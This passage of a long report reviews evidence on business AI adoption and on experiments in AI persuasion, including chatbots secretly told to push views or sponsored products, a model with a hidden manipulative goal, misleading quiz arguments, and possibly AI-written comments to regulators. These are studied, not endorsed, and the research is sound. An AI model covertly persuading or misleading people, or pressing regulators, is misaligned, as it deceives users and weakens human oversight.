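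Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the main reason the estimates diverge, but they seem to explain only a small part of the gap between the figures for companies and executives. Weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it from 18% to only 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper. That accounts for 14 of the gap's 60 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably comes from how the questions are worded and who answers them. Allen suggests that businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to present their companies as AI users.

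The samples differ too. Ramp's customers may be early adopters, as Epoch AI warns, and 36% of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue. Results can differ widely even within one country and one year. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026), from a German industry association, puts business use at 57%, while the official figure is 37%. A change over time within one survey is therefore much better evidence about speed than a comparison between two surveys.

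### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on surveys because it measures what people are willing to pay for AI. In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown roughly tenfold a year through 2025. Few companies have grown that fast, and such growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mostly hype.

OpenAI's more recent figures are less clear. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. It reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year before, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Two flat months are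 too few to establish a trend, and customers who leave OpenAI for a competitor are still using AI. The totals also depend on accounting, since a $70 billion figure that circulated in September counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

Revenue also doesn't measure how widely companies have changed, because much of it can come from a few heavy users. Allen raises the possibility that demand from a few areas, such as software engineering, could justify the current investment in AI. Revenue could then rise sharply while most insurers and hospitals worked much as before. Price is also starting to matter, with about a fifth of McKinsey's respondents saying that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI.

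### Professionals who don't wait for their institutions

Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue that company surveys might miss the adoption that matters most. The group, which expects very rapid AI progress, makes this argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that institutions rarely use modern machine learning for consequential decisions about individuals, such as predicting sepsis or the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Alexander replies that an institution had to adopt such tools before its staff could use them. A hospital's medical director sat through meetings, signed a contract worth millions, had the tool integrated and sent the doctors to training. A doctor can skip these steps with a chatbot and simply type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything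 looks wrong, as Alexander and many of his colleagues regularly do. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. He concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted.

The surveys support the first half of this argument. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI for their tasks in 23% of American businesses, while 18% of businesses use it in a business function. Among workers, if 41% use AI but only 32% have an employer that reports using it, at least 9% must be using it at companies that don't report using it. This is a rough estimate because the 41% and 32% come from different surveys. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the disagreement between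 surveys, since executives themselves report so much adoption.

Whether the boldest adopters set the pace depends on what they can change alone. Alexander's main examples are the AI companies, which face little regulation and already use their newest models to do research. If that research produces much better AI, hospitals' caution will hardly have slowed it. But one bold doctor with a chatbot can't shorten a hospital's waiting list, because that takes changes to scheduling, staffing and record systems. The Washington think tank CSIS points out in *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious About the AI Adoption Gap* that, outside software development, AI that connects to a company's own systems rarely comes ready-made.

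Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many people can use AI while each uses it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. That seems right, since one good answer about a diagnosis can matter more than a month of AI-written emails. Data on hours therefore need to be read together with data on results.

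AI use and its reported effects both still look modest. About 12% of American workers used generative AI every day in late 2025, according to Allen. The best evidence from executives comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the companies used AI, the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. 89% reported no effect on their company's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share reporting no effect on employment rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.7%, in the two years to early 2026.

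AI may still have raised productivity at these companies by too little for executives to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's numbers imply that AI made the affected hours about 25% more productive. If everyone in a company used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week with that result, productivity would rise by about 0.9%. An executive could easily miss a gain that small among the ordinary ups and downs in sales. But few executives would miss a gain like the one factories made when they installed unit drive, so many companies probably hadn't reorganized around AI to similar effect by the start of 2026.

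A more recent McKinsey survey, from the summer of 2026, had similar results. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any of their organization's operating profit to it, about the same as a year before. People may overestimate how much time they save. They may also spend the time they do save on tasks that don't earn the company anything, such as polishing reports that few people read.

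There is some evidence of larger effects. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, Ilaria Colajanni (2026) found that higher AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity in Europe between 2021 and 2025, especially where companies used AI to recognize images or automate processes. Higher productivity could be partly causing adoption, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive companies were more likely to use AI.

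*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that companies that had put AI into more business functions, or invested more in their operations to use it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Use by individual workers had no significant link to job cuts once the analysis controlled for those two factors. Job cuts are only one sign of reorganized work, and not necessarily a good one. Still, the finding bears directly on the dispute between Alexander and his opponents, because it suggests that individual use and integration have different effects, and that even a lot of individual use doesn't amount to integration.

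Most companies have not yet integrated AI deeply. Of the American businesses that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer functions. Most smaller EU companies that use AI or automated management tools call their use limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Nine in ten German companies told Bitkom that they were only getting started with AI.

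Large organizations are changing faster than smaller ones. The share of McKinsey's respondents at large organizations who reported scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Almost a third of all respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with AI coding tools. Narayanan gave a similar change in the software industry as his example of adaptation, and he expected it to take decades. An organization had to forgo only one product or feature to be counted, but the result suggests that part of that change has already begun.

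AI has spread quickly, especially among individuals, but the evidence that organizations have absorbed it is much weaker. Executives expect larger effects soon, and Yotzov and colleagues report that executives forecast, on average, 1.4% higher productivity and 0.7% lower employment over the next three years. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism, because the share of McKinsey's respondents who expected job cuts in 2025 was about double the share who reported any a year later.

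### What would show that AI is speeding its own adoption

Adoption can speed up because prices fall, products improve and companies copy successful competitors, even if AI does none of the selling, integration or training. Faster adoption alone therefore wouldn't show that AI is helping to deploy itself. The evidence would have to separate that effect from the other causes.

A company that expects to use AI within six months has some idea of how slow its lawyers and IT department are. If AI began to do their work, adoption should start to exceed companies' plans. In late 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. By late 2025, plans and results nearly matched, at just over 20% and just over 21%. In surveys between December 2025 and May 2026,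 20 to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI six months later, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of November, 25% were. This small change is consistent with self-deployment, but better planning or a slightly more popular product could also explain it.

The time from first use to measurable results would be more informative than adoption figures, because it includes the time spent reorganizing. If AI were shortening this time, companies that started in 2026 should see an effect on profit or output sooner than similar companies that started in 2024. McKinsey's figure, flat at 37%, shows no such change yet, although an average over all organizations could hide faster progress among the newest adopters.

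A controlled trial would be the most convincing test of whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Researchers could give a group of companies the same AI product and randomly choose half of them to receive AI agents that handle the security questionnaires, connect the software and train the staff. The other half would rely on people for that work. If the companies with agents reached the same results months earlier, the product's quality and price couldn't explain the difference.

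## How well AI persuades in experiments

Researchers have tested one part of self-deployment, persuasion, in controlled trials. In the largest ones, text conversations that typically lasted 9 to 14 minutes moved people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale, and AI did better than champion debaters. Most of that shift had disappeared when researchers asked again months later. AI also got people to sign petitions and give money to charity, but the techniques that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures.

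### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first state their opinion on an issue. One question in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, was whether the US should raise its federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to $15. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to one of two groups. The treatment group chats with an AI instructed to change their minds. The control group does something unrelated, such as watching a video or chatting with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone states their opinion again.

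The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. If both groups start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the treatment group finishes at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. The treatment group moved 11 points, but the control group moved 2 points without anyone trying to persuade it.

The control group matters most when the AI argues against each person's starting view. Someone who first answers 95 has much more room to move down than up, so even a careless second answer will tend to look like persuasion. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) mostly worked this way, and the paper acknowledges that the change in people's answers isn't a clean measure of persuasion.

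A 9-point effect on opinions is an average shift, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or a tenth of them by 90. For actions such as signing a petition, a 9-point effect means nine extra signatures per 100 participants. In both cases, the researchers guarantee exposure by paying people to take part in the conversation.

### What makes one AI more persuasive than another

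*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. People could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but they averaged seven. A conversation with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

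The experiments varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person.

| Change | Points added to the persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of the same size but with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-source models) | 2.3 |
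| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

At a gain of 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, matching the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o would take about 160 times as much computing power. Among commercial models, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness. General progress in AI therefore doesn't guarantee much more persuasive models, and a developer can make a model more persuasive without waiting for that progress.

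The second model in the table had learned from more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. The AI drafted at least 12 replies each time, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

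Personalization had surprisingly little effect, given how much people worry about it. None of the methods added more than a point, even when the AI knew a person's age, party, starting opinion and reasons for holding it. But these experiments don't measure how much it helps to know what a good salesperson knows, such as which software a company uses and when its current contract ends.

The settings that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Another AI model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the claims accurate overall. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The AI made about 22 claims in each of these conversations,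 compared with an average of about 6, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. A model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model told to use facts. This is mildly reassuring, since it means an honest persuader needn't be at a disadvantage. But a company that uses such an AI to sell software could easily impress a manager in the first conversation, then lose the sale when the customer's security staff check what the AI said.

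### AI against champion debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can persuade better than skilled people. They compared several AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in all. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

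| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | About 13 conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

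The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, and the best of them could win £1,000. AI's effect was still more than 1.5 times theirs. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none exceeded AI's average. Among participants who started out opposed to a policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

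Next, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their old conversations had changed someone's opinion, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but AI still beat them by 4.1 points, compared with 6.0 in their first experiment. The 4.6 in the table isn't a fair comparison because it uses AI's average over three experiments. The debaters' own effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance.

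Making the AI slower and briefer reduced its lead over the debaters much more than coaching the debaters did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held one group of AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

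### The amount of information

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that AI persuades by delivering more information in the same conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their effects. When the analysis adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over people. The 2025 experiments also support this explanation, because instructing the AI to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than seven alternative instructions did, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values.

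This is good evidence but not conclusive, because the limits on length and speed changed more than the number of claims. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and said they learned less from it, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less. It's also unclear why more claims would persuade. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, since their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

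If information explains AI's lead, the size of that lead depends a lot on the setting. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time to read and think. People talk several times faster than that, so the lead could well shrink in a phone call or a meeting. The experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which salespeople do all the time. And when a decision takes weeks, a human team has plenty of time to collect 37 facts and put them in a memo. AI's main advantage would then be that it is cheap, rather than that each conversation is more convincing.

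The effects also fade. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The imaginary company in the earlier example took six months just to decide on a purchase, and a single conversation would have lost most of its effect by then. An AI can talk to someone every week, but these experiments didn't measure whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

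### Getting people to act

To get a contract signed, an AI has to change what people do as well as what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, using 14,779 British adults and real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament, asylum seekers' right to work and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to open another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also offered participants a bonus they could donate, and AI raised donations by about 5% of the bonus.

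Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither shows a clear link, but the estimates are rough because they compare so few groups. A standard 95% interval for the first runs from about -0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship could exist. The correlations also compare groups, not individuals, so people who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign.

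Presenting facts about the issue again worked well for changing opinions, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies did best, adding 23.7. The choice of strategy mattered less than having the conversation at all, since even the least effective one worked well.

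One reason for the difference may be that AI changed opinions in some people and prompted action in others. The effect on opinions was concentrated among participants who did not already support the petition, and the effect on signing among those who did. Someone who already wants electoral reform doesn't need more facts about it, but may never have got round to signing a petition. If the same holds for companies, AI might do more to hurry managers who already want to adopt AI than to persuade those who don't. This is only a guess, though, because signing a contract is a much bigger step than signing a petition.

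The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans* compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and found no remaining effect from either.

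The amount of information explains the AI's lead over canvassers less well than its lead over debaters. The AI was instructed to give facts about what a donation achieves rather than about the issue in general. Participants also rated it much higher than the canvassers for helping them make a concrete plan and for building their commitment. The experiment didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it isn't clear whether the canvassers would have caught up with one.

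### Can AI persuade people against their own interest?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", particularly people working in teams and especially teams with simple automated tools. Their reason, which they also gave for a similar prediction about forecasting, was that the outcome depends so much on chance that people are already close to the best anyone can do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they add that human ability isn't fixed by biology, because people get better as their tools do. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says that of their predictions, this is the one he has thought about longest without finding a decisive refutation.

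The debaters' defeat doesn't refute it, because participants only gave opinions and had nothing to lose by changing them. The charity experiment comes closer to refuting it, since it had trained rivals and people gave up real money. But giving 21 pence to help children is barely against the interest of someone who cares about them.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) offers a better test of self-interest. Participants took a quiz and earned money for correct answers while a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, participants went along with Claude 45.7% of the time and with human partners 35.4% of the time, losing money when they did. The human partners could earn money for succeeding, but they were members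 of the public with no special training. Untrained people did far worse than debaters in the later experiments, so Claude's 10-point lead is weak evidence of how it would do against professionals.

Claude's lead in the quiz also shrank as participants gained experience. It started about 13 points ahead of the human partners, counting both right and wrong answers, and lost about one point per question. Participants who saw through one of Claude's false arguments agreed with it less often afterwards, while seeing through a human partner's false argument made no clear difference. It would be harder to mislead the same customer for months than to mislead a customer once.

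Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations about investments, health supplements and public policy. They studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Compared with reading one-sided information cards, talking to the AI made people more likely to switch their preferred investment and to stake a small bonus on their choice. The results for supplements were much weaker, and in one version the AI did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. The study did not compare the AI with human persuaders. Akbulut and colleagues also note that researchers can't ethically cause participants real harm, which rules out the most direct test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

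| Experiment | Trained human rivals | People acted | Against their own interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Yes | No | No |
| Charity donations | Yes | Yes | Small cost, for a good cause |
| Petitions | No | Yes | No |
| Quiz with wrong answers | No | Yes | Yes, but only because AI misled them |
| Investments and supplements | No | Yes | Unclear |

No experiment meets all three conditions, so the prediction is still untested, but the reason behind it looks much weaker. If trained people were already near the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI could not have beaten world-class debaters by more than half. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the debaters worked alone and without tools. When the AI was slowed down, it did no better than the debaters, which suggests that they mainly lacked speed. A team with a folder of ready-made arguments might have been fast enough, and that would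 be easy to test.

The prediction also matters less for adoption than for oversight. Buying a useful AI system is usually in a company's interest, so a sales agent rarely has to persuade a buyer to act against its own interest. In oversight, an AI company might want a regulator to approve something the regulator should refuse.

### Large purchases, committees and professional sceptics

These experiments involved tiny sums. The largest bonus in the petition study was £4, while the coding tool in Amodei's example could cost a large company $50 million. People generally take more care over big decisions. They can ask for a second opinion or a trial period, and they have to explain themselves if the decision goes wrong. AI's persuasive effect could be much smaller for large purchases, or it could be larger if buyers with a lot at stake pay closer attention to good arguments.

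Every participant also decided alone, but companies often decide in groups, and a group's voting rule can change how much persuasion affects the outcome. Suppose that five managers each have a 50% chance of approving a purchase, and that talking to an AI raises each manager's chance to 63%. If they vote independently and a majority is enough, the chance that the purchase is approved rises from 50% to about 73%. If any one of them can veto it, the chance rises only from about 3% to 10%. Real managers also talk to each other, so one who spots a false claim can warn the rest.

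Lawyers, auditors and security reviewers also differ from the participants in that doubting what sellers tell them is part of their job. Some evidence suggests that doubt helps. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, a short general warning that AI can be persuasive made people less susceptible to it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that an AI arguing for economists' consensus views persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A reviewer knows from the start that a vendor's AI is arguing for the vendor. Reviewers also have days to check its claims, while the participants had only a 14-minute chat. If a third of 37 claims turned out to be false, the long list that impressed the participants would give reviewers a reason to refuse.

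## Whether AI persuasion reaches the people who decide

Participants in the laboratory experiments were paid to talk with a persuasive AI, but a company that wants to use AI to sell to a hospital has to reach somebody with a say in the purchase and hold that person's attention. If the AI changes the person's mind, that person still has to answer colleagues' objections, and somebody has to turn the new view into a decision. Even reaching the people who decide can be difficult. If three managers must all sign, and a message has a 60% chance of reaching each of them independently, it reaches all three only 22% of the time.

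In the best field experiment so far, hidden persuasion by an everyday chatbot had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation. AI is much more persuasive with people who seek advice, such as shoppers. The evidence on regulators and legislators comes mostly from individual campaigns, and it is hard to tell how much AI contributed to any of them.

### Eight weeks with a secretly persuasive chatbot

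In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what might happen if the maker of a popular chatbot secretly instructed it to influence its users. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They chose universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, as the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up naturally in conversations about jobs, money or AI.

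Participants spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. A computer then assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion.** For eight weeks, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, at most once per conversation.
- **Control.** People used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- **One open conversation.** People used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

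On a five-point scale, the hidden persuasion shifted opinions by about 0.05 points and the open conversation by about 0.49 (0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations). In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have moved about 1% of votes in the intended direction and an open conversation about 21%. The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant, and weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect.

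This is partly because many people never heard the argument. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of those conversations. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to just a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. That raised the share to 60%, which they estimated would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks.

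But low exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of hearing the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard the argument, its effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. So people whom the chatbot never reached account for roughly a factor of two, and its weak effect on those it did reach accounts for a factor of five.

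The messages were probably too short to do much. A typical hidden attempt included 54 words about basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 words in the open conversation. That explanation fits the laboratory finding that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information. Repetition didn't seem to help either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. People in the top third of these predictions heard the argument more than twice as often as people in the bottom third, but were no more persuaded.

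The AI models themselves could persuade. In a separate survey experiment, single conversations about basic income with the two models behind the chatbot shifted opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. The researchers also paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be positive about it. Their opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The difference seems to be that these participants were already discussing the subject.

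Hidden persuasion also had a downside for the chatbot's provider. People in that group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could bring up the subject it wants to push more often or argue harder, but users and outside auditors would then notice the persuasion more easily.

The experiment covered one issue that few people care much about, and its paid participants knew they were in a study. The researchers gave the chatbot one deliberately restrained instruction and didn't train it to persuade. They expect even smaller effects on issues where people have firm views, but a determined company might achieve larger ones.

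For the adoption of AI, the choice of subject is probably the most important limitation. Few people ever discuss basic income with a chatbot, but people who use one at work discuss their work with it every day. When someone asks for help with a backlog of invoices, the chatbot could easily recommend a product that processes them. Exposure would probably be less of a problem at work, although the person asking may have no say in what the company buys.

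### When people ask what to buy

When people shop with a chatbot, they raise the subject themselves. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to keep, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

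| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

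The last column gives people who noticed no promotion an accuracy of zero. The warning and labels reduced the chatbot's influence so little that the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it much less effective, but the share was still twice what chance would produce.

Afterwards, participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, and the groups did not reliably differ. The chatbot had a large effect on which book people chose, but no clear effect on whether they wanted a book more than a dollar. If company purchases work the same way, AI might influence which AI product a company buys more than whether it buys one. That would help the seller but do little to speed up adoption.

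This persuasion was also easy because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random. Those books were on average no worse than the others, so participants lost little by taking the chatbot's advice. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. Most people still kept their book, but a company about to spend millions would usually get competing offers before choosing.

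### A sales agent on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a much larger trial of whether AI increases sales. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to different groups. Some had no AI agent, some could chat with Javo, an agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, and others could chat with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, another group could chat with the site's own staff.

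Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Of the people who chatted with it during staffed hours, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a serious sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. A conversation cost 6 cents with Javo and $3.40 with a person. Both AI agents told visitors that they were AI. In an older experiment on loan renewals that Tannenbaum cites, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%.

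Benjamin Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, many of the websites came from the company's network, and nobody registered the study in advance or independently reviewed its statistics. The plan was to count Javo as no worse than staff if it was at most 10% behind, but the results mention a margin of 7%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because even the pessimistic end of the estimate puts Javo only 5% behind.

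A bigger puzzle is that Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, when Tannenbaum had expected 1 to 4%. Javo earned only 10.0% more than having no agent, which implies that adding the GPT-5.2 agent to a website lowered its revenue by about 6%. That is possible, but Tannenbaum cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a generative AI chatbot raised a retailer's sales by 16.3%. The size of the gap is also hard to explain. Only 8% of visitors chatted with either agent, and those who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy or become a lead. For that alone to raise revenue from all visitors by 16.9%, the people who chatted would have to account for nearly four-fifths of revenue. They may also have placed larger orders, but an independent replication would be useful.

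Even if the results are right, they come mostly from sites that sold things like furniture, skincare and hotel rooms. The closest cases to a company buying AI were three logistics providers that sell to other businesses. For them, success meant a qualified sales lead, which is the start of a six-month purchasing decision. An agent that produces leads for a fiftieth of the usual price could let a software company approach many more customers, but the trial didn't measure how many of them would sign or how quickly.

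*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) argues that general chatbots behave like advisers, not salespeople. Its main evidence is a count of phrases in a chatbot's first replies in 279 old conversations where people seemed to be asking what to buy. Of those replies, 63 included wording such as "recommend" or "best option", and none included wording such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Tannenbaum acknowledges that this count doesn't measure sales. The paper also reports a small test of a model instructed to act as a sales representative. The model proposed a next step in all five scenarios instead of two, but it picked the right product no more often.

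The title therefore claims much more than the evidence supports. The bookshop experiment also used general models, and a simple instruction made them very effective promoters. If ordinary chatbots rarely push people to buy, that is largely because nobody has told them to, and an AI company could do so at any time.

### Letters to air regulators

Regulators are easier to reach than voters or managers in one respect, because the law often requires them to accept public comments. Anyone who can produce comments easily is therefore guaranteed to reach at least the agency's staff. The best-known case involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California.

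In June 2025, the district's board voted on rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times first reported the story, and Government Technology also ran it, under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

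Neither of that headline's two claims is certain. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies the company used AI in this campaign. He does confirm that it offers AI tools that personalize messages. Environmental groups doubt the denial and have asked state and local prosecutors to investigate. The district's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders to check the letters, but only five replied. Two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. That is alarming, but five replies are far too few to show how many of the 20,000 letters were fake.

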